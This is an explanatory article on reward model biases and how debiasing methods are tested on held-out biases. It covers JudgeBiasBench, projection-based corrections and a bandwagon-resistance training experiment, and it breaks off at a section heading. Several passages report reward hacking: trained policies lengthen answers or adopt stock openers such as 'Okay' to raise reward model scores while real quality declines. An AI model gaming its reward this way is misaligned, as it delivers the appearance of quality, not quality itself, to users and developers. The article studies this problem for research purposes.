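# Testing reward model debiasing on biases the method has not seen

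## Reward models, their biases and the purpose of a held-out test

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, picked the better of two answers. They then use its scores to train a second language model, the policy, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is useful because most people can tell which of two explanations or short stories they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one.

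Reward models often give higher scores for features that do not make an answer better, such as extra length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. A reward model that consistently prefers such a feature has a bias, and a policy trained on its scores tends to acquire that bias. Researchers have published many methods for removing particular biases, and some argue that their methods also guard against biases nobody named in advance. That claim is hard to test, because a bias no longer counts as unknown if the designers had it in mind, put it into the training data or checked for it while choosing settings. A fair test needs a held-out bias, which the designers use only for the final measurement and not to design, train or tune the method.

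### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

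where x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. In the example, this loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second, so training changes the scores more when the annotator's choice is the one the model rated less likely.

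*Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on the subject gives a typical training pair. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and the wavelengths involved, while the rejected one offers only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The chosen answer is more informative, but it is also slightly longer, more technical and more formal, and the label does not record which of these properties led to the choice.

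### How length gets into the score

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) attributes label bias to the fact that a preference label records which answer is better but not why, so a reward model can reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgments. A spurious feature is one that predicts the preferred answer in the training data without being a reason to prefer it. Length is the best-studied candidate. If longer answers win somewhat more often, scoring them higher lowers the training loss, whatever the annotators' reasons for preferring them.

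The imbalance in the data can be quite small. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets: human-labelled answers to open questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). A rule of always choosing the longer answer would have been right in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Yet when they sampled eight answers to the same prompt and scored them with a reward model trained on the data, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. This was partly because the reward models learned little from most pairs during training, and the pairs on which they became confident, rightly or wrongly, were largely those where the length rule applied.

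Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation but cut accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

More comparisons of the same kind may not help either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite a known identifiability result that many different reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the dataset is. A spurious feature can then be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Length is hard to classify as one or the other even in principle, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

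Reward models can also be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models grade-school mathematics problems with concise and wordy versions of the same correct solution. An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised wordiness enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one in some cases.

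### Counterfactual pairs and bias strength

Correlations like those above don't separate length from the other features that tend to accompany it. To isolate one feature, researchers use a counterfactual pair, which is two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks what regular exercise does for health. The base answer lists three benefits in one plain sentence: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The altered answer makes the same three points in a long, padded sentence.

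Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, turn such pairs into a number. For a feature A, the bias strength is the average difference in score between the version with the feature and the version without it:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\,\big]$$

Bias strength is the average difference over prompts and over the pairs for each prompt. If three pairs give differences of +0.8, +0.3 and −0.2, the bias strength is +0.3. A positive value alone does not establish a bias, because the feature may improve the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also require that a strong language model, acting as judge, prefer the version with the feature less than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human votes for the same purpose.

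The weakness of this method is that the two texts match only "as nearly as possible" in other respects. In the exercise example, the padded sentence also mentions jogging, a duration of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so a score difference could come from the added content or from the length. Wang and colleagues try to limit the problem by asking for minimal edits and by using rewriting models from three different companies. They reason that a bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style. Both teams also rewrite twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it, so that they compare two rewritten texts rather than a rewritten text and an original.

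### How a policy exploits a bias

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. If the reward model overrates length, best-of-N will tend to pick one of the longer answers, but it can only pick from answers the policy can already write. Before reinforcement learning, Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy wrote answers of about 100 tokens (word fragments) on average, and the longest of eight samples averaged 141, so best-of-eight selection from that policy could not average more than 141 tokens, however biased the reward model was.

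Reinforcement learning can go further, because it changes the policy itself. After training with PPO, a standard algorithm, the same policy's answers averaged 230 tokens. The shift to longer answers accounted for 98% of the gain in reward.

The usual training objective rewards high scores and charges for distance from the starting policy, which researchers call the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

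D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference policy would write two equally good answers equally often, and a length bias adds 0.5 to the score of the longer one, the optimal policy with β at 0.5 writes the longer answer e¹, or about 2.7, times as often as the shorter one. With β at 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148.

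In the formula, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues stress. A high enough score can also make up for a very low starting probability. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes a judge that agrees with the true reward on typical answers but overrates a few rare ones, and training concentrates on those rare answers. It therefore matters whether researchers check a reward model on a fixed set of answers (the audit distribution) or on answers that an optimised policy writes (the policy-induced distribution).

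Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this in a clinical counselling model that they trained against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward model's score kept climbing, while results on an external counselling benchmark improved early on and then declined. They then added about 15,000 pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training pairs, marking replies that used the discovered exploits as worse, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was practically unchanged, at 78.6% against 78.5%. A policy trained on the new model again improved and then declined on the benchmark, and the exploits it found were mostly different ones. The result comes from one task and one proprietary reward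 model, but it illustrates why success against known biases is weak evidence of success against new ones.

### Methods that need a named bias and methods that do not

Debiasing methods change the training data, the training objective or the finished model. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite rejected answers so that they display a bias, then add the rewrites to the training data as further rejected answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training objective that penalises the reward model for carrying information about a chosen attribute, such as length, in its internal states. Fein and colleagues edit the finished model. They average the difference between its internal activations on answers with and without a feature, then subtract the resulting direction before the model computes its score.

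All of these examples need a named bias, since somebody has to write the rewriting instruction, label the attribute or collect the contrasting answers. Other methods do not. Singhal and colleagues tried random pairing, which treats an answer to the prompt as the winner and an answer to an unrelated prompt as the loser. Information-bottleneck methods such as InfoRM compress the model's internal representation and aim to remove irrelevant features, though Li and colleagues object that this is not guaranteed without an explicit constraint on the biased attribute. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) automates the search for a reward model's failures and adds them to the training data. It presents this as a method to combine with others, not as a universal solution.

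Random pairing lowered the correlation between score and length on all three datasets without hurting accuracy, but its effect on answer length after reinforcement learning varied. WebGPT answers were 139 tokens long instead of 230, Stack answers hardly changed, and RLCD answers were longer than with the ordinary reward model, at 112 tokens against 94. Random pairing is not designed around a particular bias, but length was not a held-out bias here either. Singhal and colleagues included the method partly because it had reduced the length correlation in preliminary experiments.

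### Three levels of held-out test

The easiest test uses new examples of a target bias, meaning a bias that the method was designed, trained or tuned to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained against length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, and then measured the same five features on pairs made from other questions. Average disagreement with human preferences fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although disagreement on list structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. A result like this supports the claim that a method reduces the listed biases, on average, on prompts it has not seen, but it is not evidence about biases outside the list.

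A harder test uses a new bias from a familiar family, meaning biases similar enough that removing one can be expected to reduce the others. For example, a researcher might debias a reward model against redundant phrases, then test it on answers that needlessly restate the question. Success would be evidence that the method works across the family, which is useful to a developer who can foresee the general kind of problem but not every form of it. It would not show much beyond that, because both features make answers longer and a simple length correction might have reduced both biases.

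Only testing on a new bias from a new family directly measures whether a method protects against biases nobody thought of. For example, a researcher might debias on length and formatting, then test on flattery. The strength of the evidence depends much more on the number of families withheld than on the number of prompts, because ten thousand flattering answers still test only one kind of bias. The leave-one-bias-out procedure withholds each bias or family in turn and debiases on the rest, so a single list of biases provides several such tests.

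Results at the harder levels can be mixed. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges, which are language models prompted to compare answers and are closely related to reward models. A bias detector was trained on four biases: the order of the answers, verbosity, emotional framing and "bandwagon" cues about majority opinion. It was then used, without retraining, to advise three judges on three biases it had not been trained on. In five of the nine combinations of judge and bias, the judge was less accurate than with no detector. The extra round of review probably did not cause this, because accuracy rose in all nine combinations when the judge reviewed its own verdict, although the prompt in that condition named the bias.

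The detector's effect varied by bias, which the average doesn't show. With its advice, all three judges got better at resisting fabricated citations, with one judge's accuracy rising from 51.0% to 61.8%, but all three got worse on professional-looking formatting. A fabricated citation and a false report of majority opinion both appeal to what other people supposedly believe, so the improvement may be transfer within a family of biases, but it could equally be transfer to a new family. Yin and colleagues list their biases without grouping them, and which level of test the detector passed depends on the grouping.

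## Sorting biases into families: JudgeBiasBench

Researchers need a list of biases and a rule for grouping them to tell whether a debiasing method works on a new family of biases or only on a familiar one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides both. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases in four groups. The researchers ran it on reward models and on generative judges, which write out their verdicts.

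| Bias | What the judge favours | Group | Test pairs | Reward models (%) | Generative judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer answers | Superficial quality | 291 | 24.6 | 39.0 |
| Authority | Citations and references | Superficial quality | 380 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| Beauty | Attractive formatting | Superficial quality | 304 | 36.2 | 33.7 |
| Assertiveness | Confident wording | Superficial quality | 351 | 17.6 | 27.0 |
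| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | Superficial quality | 295 | 16.2 | 27.5 |
| Sentiment | A particular emotional tone | Superficial quality | 397 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| Concreteness | Specific figures and technical terms | Superficial quality | 362 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
| Superficial reflection | A second answer framed as a rethink | Context | 500 | – | 14.0 |
| Bandwagon | The supposed majority choice | Context | 500 | – | 25.3 |
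| Position | The answer shown first | Presentation | 500 | – | 24.9 |
| Gender | Answers that don't state a gender | Diversity | 327 | 25.9 | 18.4 |
| Race | Answers that don't state a race | Diversity | 297 | 31.5 | 23.9 |

The last two columns show how often a correct judgment turned wrong once the cue was present, averaged over seven reward models and eleven generative judges.

### Adding a bias to a pair of answers

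For each bias, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 pairs of answers that human annotators had already compared. For the seven superficial-quality biases, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) rewrote both answers, weakening the feature that the bias favors in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. In their example of authority bias, the wrong answer is that 0.11 is greater than 0.9, and it cites an impressive-sounding reference work.

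The other groups need no rewriting. For bandwagon bias, the researchers insert a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. For superficial reflection, they put a hesitant phrase between the two answers, so that the second reads like a correction of the first. For position bias, they only need to show the worse answer first. For gender and race, they add an opening such as "I am a woman" to the better answer.

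Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer the better one. For example, when a user had written "I want to argue with you", the formatting rewrite turned the weaker reply into a useful guide to debating. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a stronger model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) compare the answers again in every pair with a rewritten answer or an added identity statement. They kept only the pairs where its choice still matched the human annotators' choice, which removed 209 of the 500 length pairs.

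The filter discards a pair when the verifier's ranking differs from the original, which may happen because the rewrite improved the answer or because the cue biased the verifier. Pairs of the second kind are some of the most effective examples of bias, so discarding them may make judges look more robust than they are. The remaining pairs seem sound. Two PhD students reviewed 100 of them and found the intended feature in 95% and the original order of quality intact in 97%.

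### Separating a bias from a judging error

Zhou and colleagues call a judge biased if its verdicts shift systematically when irrelevant attributes or the surrounding context change but the quality of the answers does not. They treat misjudging quality through a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability as an error rather than a bias. For example, a judge can accept an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7 without being influenced by any irrelevant feature. Some earlier benchmarks counted such failures as biases, but JudgeBiasBench leaves them out.

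The benchmark's main measure, the bias sensitivity rate (BSR), follows this distinction:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly at first and wrongly with the cue}}{\text{pairs judged correctly at first}}$$

If a judge gets 400 of 500 original pairs right and then gets 60 of those 400 wrong with the cue, its BSR is 15%. The 100 pairs it misjudged from the start don't count. This excludes many errors that the cue didn't cause, but not all, because a judge that was only just right about a pair might change its verdict after any rewording.

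The distinction matters for held-out tests. Suppose a debiasing method happens to make a reward model better at arithmetic. If the held-out "bias" consists of overlooked arithmetic mistakes, the score will improve even though resistance to irrelevant cues has not carried over.

### How susceptible judges are

Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models did best among the reward models, each with an overall BSR of 11.4%. The other five ranged from 20.6% to 26.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to larger and better-curated preference data. Generative judges varied more, from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model fine-tuned for judging. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers tested reward models on only nine biases, so the overall rates for the two kinds of judge are not directly comparable. A reward model scores each answer separately, so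 the order of two answers cannot affect its scores.

Good accuracy on the original pairs did not guarantee a low BSR. Zhou and colleagues single out two reward models that did well on those pairs but had overall BSRs of 23.3% and 26.6%.

JudgeBiasBench also concludes that reward models are particularly prone to gender and race bias. The rates are high, but a reward model might be penalising an irrelevant sentence rather than an identity. In the test, an answer to a factual question opens with a statement of the writer's race, which is odd in itself, while the competing answer has no added opening.

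### Training on every group of biases

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist the biases. They took pairs from another preference dataset and had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that displayed a chosen bias, such as a confident answer with a subtle factual mistake. They then trained reward models with a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

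Here s⁺, s⁻ and s̃ᵢ are the scores of the chosen answer, the original rejected answer and each added biased answer. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to score differences. Suppose τ is 1, the chosen answer scores 2, the rejected answer scores 1 and a biased answer scores 3. The loss is then 1.41. Lowering the biased answer's score to 1 reduces the loss to 0.55, so training pushes the scores of biased wrong answers down.

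The BSR of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.4% without any biased answers to 12.2% with one biased answer for each ordinary rejected answer. Its agreement with the reference labels rose from 87.4% to 90.6% on one general benchmark, RewardBench, but fell from 62.3% to 58.3% on another, JudgeBench.

Zhou and colleagues added training examples from all the groups, so every bias in the final test was a target bias. This is the easiest level of test, because it uses only new examples of known biases. However, the test pairs came from a different dataset, and a different model rewrote them, which is evidence that the improvement does not depend on one writer's style.

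The trained reward model may also have learned a new shortcut. It was right on 80.5% of pairs with the cue but only 75.5% of the original pairs, while the model trained without the biased answers scored 58.4% and 74.3%. The cue always appeared in a wrong answer in the added training examples, so the model may have learned to count citations or confidence against an answer. The filter could also explain part of the gap, since it kept pairs on which a strong model could still identify the better answer. Scores on gender and race alone would help to separate these explanations. For those biases, the identity cue is in the wrong answer in the training examples but in the right answer in the test, so a model that had only learned to penalize the cue should do badly.

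*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a separate model trained to detect biased verdicts. When trained on labels without reasoning, the detector tended to treat shorter answers as better. The full version was trained on examples of length, position, bandwagon and sentiment bias together. Its generalisation tests, like those of bias-aware training, used known biases in new settings. One test combined two of the biases in one pair, and another moved length bias from mathematics problems to factual questions. On the factual questions, the largest detector raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 71.2% to 88.2%.

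One comparison in Zhou and colleagues' paper hints that training on polished wrong answers in general protects a reward model less than training on examples of the particular biases in the test. OffsetBias, an older dataset, also pairs serious mistakes with superficially attractive qualities, but it wasn't designed around these twelve biases. A reward model had a BSR of 29.6% after training on OffsetBias, against 12.2% after bias-aware training. This isn't a clean held-out test, because OffsetBias overlaps with the superficial-quality group. Zhou and colleagues also used a different loss function for each model, which may account for part of the gap.

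### Four ways to draw a family

A proper leave-one-bias-out test would be easy to build on this benchmark, since each training example is labeled with the bias it displays. It is harder to decide when two biases are different enough for one to serve as a held-out test of the other. There are at least four criteria for this, and they often conflict.

Researchers can group biases by meaning, or what the cue conveys to a reader. Citations, technical detail and confident wording all make an answer sound expert, so they seem to belong together. This criterion is easy to apply and requires no experiments, but reasonable people will disagree about which biases belong together. For example, fabricated citations and bandwagon cues can look related, but JudgeBiasBench puts them in different groups. A similarity that is obvious to a reader may also have no effect on how a reward model computes its score.

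Zhou and colleagues' groups match their four methods of adding a bias: rewriting, extra context, reordering and an added opening. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the earlier benchmark CoBBLEr makes a related distinction between implicit biases, such as order and length, and induced ones, such as bandwagon and distractor cues. The way a bias is added can leave traces in the examples. If the same model writes the training examples for authority and the test examples for assertiveness, a debiasing method might learn to recognise that model's rewrites and appear to transfer between biases. A held-out test is therefore stronger if a different model or a person writes its examples.

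**Correlation in real answers.** Two features can have different meanings and still tend to occur together. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points to the score for each standard deviation of length and 0.2 for each standard deviation of confidence, and the two features correlate at 0.4. The covariance between score and confidence is then

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$$

Removing the length term halves the association between score and confidence to 0.2. A researcher who measured only this association would see a large improvement on a bias that the method never targeted, although the model still rewards confidence exactly as much as before. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that subtracting a feature's estimated linear contribution to the score leaves the coefficients on the other features unchanged, at least on the audit distribution. They also argue that removing one feature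 can push an optimised policy towards the features that correlate with it, so a correlated bias may get worse.

The counterfactual pairs in JudgeBiasBench only partly solve the problem. For biases other than length, Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one, but they applied this limit before rewriting. Citations and headings add words, so some of the authority and formatting pairs probably test length as well.

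Biases could be grouped by **whether removing one reduces the other**. This criterion is the closest to what a family is supposed to mean, but it is circular if researchers apply it using the method under test. Any successful transfer would then put the two biases in the same family, so no method could ever succeed on a new family. To avoid this, researchers would first have to establish the families with other debiasing methods and other reward models. Even then, the result might depend on the model, or removing one bias might reduce the other but not the reverse.

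Zhou and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence on whether biases in the same group share a cause. If two biases share a cause, reward models prone to one should tend to be prone to the other. Across the seven reward models in their results, the BSR for assertiveness correlates at 0.96 with the BSR for formatting. The BSR for length, however, correlates more strongly with the BSR for race (0.81) than with the BSR for formatting (0.43), even though length and formatting are in the same group. Seven models are far too few to settle the question, several come from the same developers, and some of the correlation arises because weaker reward models do worse on most biases. Still, the pattern gives little support to the idea that the superficial-quality group is one natural family.

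The most defensible approach is probably to group the biases before the test, using the first three criteria, and to put two biases in the same family if any of the three connects them. Fewer families would then count as new, but success on one would be stronger evidence that the method works on unseen biases.

### Grouping biases by how a model represents them

Fein and colleagues group biases by what happens inside the reward model. Written out, their correction removes the part of each internal activation h that lies along a feature's direction p:

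$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This worked reasonably well for length, uncertainty and position, which they call low-complexity biases. Position here means the place of the correct option in a list, whereas in JudgeBiasBench it means the order of two competing answers. The effect was especially clear for uncertainty. Before the correction, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt. Afterwards, the average drop for each model was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

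The high-complexity biases are sycophancy and model style, a preference for text that resembles the output of a particular language model. The correction worked poorly on sycophancy because the model represents useful and harmful agreement in similar ways. On one set of questions, removing the agreement direction from a reward model hardly changed how often it accepted a user's wrong suggestion when it had answered correctly before (55.4% before removal, 52.4% after). But its acceptance of correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong fell from 78.0% to 19.6%.

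Fein and colleagues checked the split by training a simple classifier to detect each feature from the activations, then removing the direction it used and training it again. They measured AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. For length, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in one model, as expected if a single direction carries the signal, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model. For style, it fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, also close to chance, which is unexpected if a single direction cannot capture that bias. The two classes are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

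There is a more basic reason not to treat these classes as families. Two biases can each have a simple direction without sharing it. If q is the direction for a second bias, then removing p changes the activation along q by

$$q \cdot h' - q \cdot h = -(p \cdot h)(p \cdot q)$$

When the two directions are perpendicular, p · q is zero and the second bias's direction keeps its full signal. Fein and colleagues' classes indicate which biases a certain kind of tool can address, but not whether removing one bias will reduce another, which they did not test. The overlap p · q between the directions for different biases would be more informative for grouping biases into families.

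### The same result under different groupings

Suppose researchers train a method on authority and concreteness, hold out assertiveness, and report a lower BSR on it. All three biases belong to the superficial-quality group, and all three make an answer sound expert. Across the seven reward models, the BSR for assertiveness correlates at 0.83 with authority and 0.73 with concreteness, compared with 0.29 with race. A method that had only learned to discount displays of expertise would therefore pass this test.

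Withholding all seven superficial-quality biases would rule out that shortcut, so success would be much stronger evidence of general protection. But a reward model would then have only the gender and race biases to train on. A failure might mean that the method does not generalise, or that two kinds of opening sentence were too little to learn from. Only two such tests are possible, because the nine biases that apply to reward models fall into two groups. A reasonable compromise would be to split the larger group, withholding authority, concreteness and assertiveness together while still training on length, formatting, sycophancy and sentiment.

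The same result can also be judged differently depending on how biases are grouped. If a method trained on length also reduces sycophancy, JudgeBiasBench counts this as success within a family the method has already seen, because it puts both biases in the same family. Fein and colleagues class length as a low-complexity bias and sycophancy as a high-complexity one, which makes the result sound like a much greater achievement. Neither grouping shows whether the two features were correlated in the test answers, and Lamparth and colleagues report that length and sycophancy are coupled in the answers of eight language models.

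The same difficulty arises with Yin and colleagues' detector, which helped judges with fabricated citations but not with formatting. JudgeBiasBench groups citations and formatting with verbosity and emotional tone, two of the biases the detector had learned from, so the detector failed on formatting within a family it had already seen. Grouping by meaning puts citations with bandwagon cues and leaves formatting on its own, which makes the failure more forgivable because it is on a new family. Under both groupings, the gain on citations is transfer within a familiar family. It would count as protection against a new family only if citations formed their own family.

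## Training on one bias and testing on others: the bandwagon experiment

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained language models to resist bandwagon bias (false reports of majority opinion), then tested them on appeals to authority, irrelevant distractions and the order of the options. The models were reasoning models answering two-option questions, so the results bear only indirectly on reward models. The design is still useful because it addresses the problem with JudgeBiasBench, where the cue always appeared in a wrong answer during training.

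### Making the cue useless

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, and each had one right and one wrong option. The researchers inserted statements such as "90% of people believe option X is better". Such statements can change a model's answer from right to wrong. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's o1 correctly answers that the Great Wall of China is not visible from space with the naked eye, but gives the opposite answer when the prompt claims a consensus that it is.

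Wang, Zhao and colleagues used what they call a conflict strategy, in which half the bandwagon cues point to the right answer and half to the wrong one. Following the crowd and opposing it are then each right half the time, so a model has to work out the answer to do better. With the obvious method, which attaches the cue to the wrong option every time, a model given two options could get every question right by picking whichever one the crowd rejects, without reading the question.

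For comparison, they trained a model with wrong-pointing cues alone. They measured robustness, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without the cue. Robustness rose from 63.6% to 84.2% for wrong-pointing cues but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% for right-pointing cues, because the model had partly learned to treat a cued answer as wrong. With the conflict strategy, robustness was 80.0% for wrong-pointing cues and 89.7% for right-pointing cues.

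The training method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With the published settings, the total rewards are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the right option | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Cue points to the wrong option | 1.6 | −0.4 |

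The data are balanced, but the rewards favor opposing the cue. Always following the cue earns 0.35 on average, guessing earns 0.525 and always opposing the cue earns 0.70. Knowing the answer earns 1.35, so reasoning is still the best strategy, but an unsure model does better by opposing the cue unless it is more than about 61% confident in the cued option. Some versions of the algorithm rescale the rewards for each question, which would remove this incentive. In practice, the main model did not learn to oppose bandwagon cues. Its accuracy was 91.9% when they pointed to the right answer and 83.3% when they pointed to the wrong one.

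### Results on the four biases

The training questions covered mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the 432 test questions covered biology, computer science, economics and health. The table gives the test results for the main model, Qwen3-4B. For the first three biases, the cue points to the wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the same model on the same data to imitate written examples of correct reasoning.

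| Test | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, SFT (%) | Accuracy, EIT (%) | Robustness, original (%) | Robustness, SFT (%) | Robustness, EIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (trained) | 70.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| Authority | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Distraction | 45.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 40.6 | 71.1 | 79.7 |
| Position, right answer first | 93.2 | 75.0 | 90.4 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 84.1 |
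| Position, right answer second | 47.7 | 75.0 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

Without any cue, accuracy was 77.0% for the original model, 82.0% after SFT and 84.4% after EIT. Some of the improvement under misleading cues therefore comes from the model getting better at answering questions in general.

The effect on authority bias largely disappears once this is taken into account. With two options, every changed answer is either a right answer turned wrong or a wrong answer turned right, so the share turned wrong is

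$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\text{robustness}) + (\text{accuracy without cue} - \text{accuracy with cue})\big]$$

With authority cues, the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one on 17.7% of all questions before EIT and 18.0% afterwards. Dividing these figures by the accuracy without a cue gives the bias sensitivity rate that JudgeBiasBench uses, which fell only slightly, from 23.0% to 21.3%. For bandwagon cues, the rate fell from 28.1% to 12.5%. Robustness to authority cues rose mainly because the trained model switched less often from a wrong answer to the right one, and a cue pointing to the wrong answer can't explain those switches.

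Another experiment in the paper fits this reading. When an authority cue was true, it raised the original model's accuracy by 7.3 points and the trained model's by 12.7. Wang, Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model checks claims instead of rejecting them. The result could equally mean that the model still defers to authority.

The gain on distraction is by far the largest, at 39.1 points on both measures, but it depends on a doubtful baseline. The original model's distraction results are almost identical on the validation and test sets, even though the sets contain different questions and its results for the other biases differ between them. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B also scored 70.8% on the same test before training, far above the 45.9% reported for the 4B model. EIT raised its score by 6.3 points and Qwen3-8B's by 5.9. The training probably transfers to distraction to some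 extent, but by much less than 39.1 points.

Training did not transfer usefully to position bias. Before training, the 4B model was 45.5 points more accurate when the right answer came first, and afterwards the gap was 49.5 points. SFT appears to have eliminated this gap, but its figures for the two positions are identical for both models and both sets of questions, so they may be a pooled result reported twice.

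SFT came close to EIT on several measures for the 4B model, but it cut the 1.7B model's accuracy without cues from 84.3% to 52.1%, barely above chance. In 50 sampled answers per method, 89% of those from SFT mentioned thinking independently, but only 12% included a calculation or derivation to check the result, compared with 91% of those from EIT. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

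It is also unclear how many of the three test biases were really held out. The bandwagon training templates include "Experts generally agree on X", which is an appeal to authority. Distraction cues differ in meaning from bandwagon cues but appear in the same place in the prompt, after the options, which the paper lists as a possible confound. If overlaps like these put two biases in the same family, position is the only test bias from a new family, and EIT failed on it.

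### What carries over to reward models

The conflict design transfers fairly directly to a reward model that gives each answer a single score. Suppose the chosen answer leads the rejected one by d on quality, and the reward model adds w points for some irrelevant feature, such as a confident opening. If the feature appears in the chosen answer in half the pairs and in the rejected answer in the other half, the average loss is

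$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d+w) - \log\sigma(d-w)\big]$$

which is lowest at w = 0. With d at 1, the loss is 0.31 when the model ignores the feature and 0.41 when it adds or subtracts a point for it. If the feature is always in the rejected answer, subtracting a point lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, and subtracting more lowers it further. Training then teaches the model to penalise the feature, not to ignore it.

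Bharadwaj and colleagues used one-sided data of this kind, in which the biased rewrite was always the rejected answer. Disagreement with people rose on sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%, as well as on list structure. They attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before training, their reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

Adding balanced pairs would weaken the bias without necessarily removing it, because the reward model would still learn to reward the feature from the ordinary training pairs if it predicts the preferred answer there. Some features also deserve a little weight. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample of training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. A reward model taught to ignore structure completely might therefore be less biased but also less accurate.

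The results themselves are harder to apply to reward models. Exam questions have known right answers, while preference labels often reflect taste and may contain the bias being studied. A bandwagon cue can also be left out of a prompt, but every answer has some length and tone. Part of EIT's success may come from teaching the model to work through the question before answering, and a reward model that outputs only a number has no written reasoning to improve.

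### An earlier test on eight withheld biases

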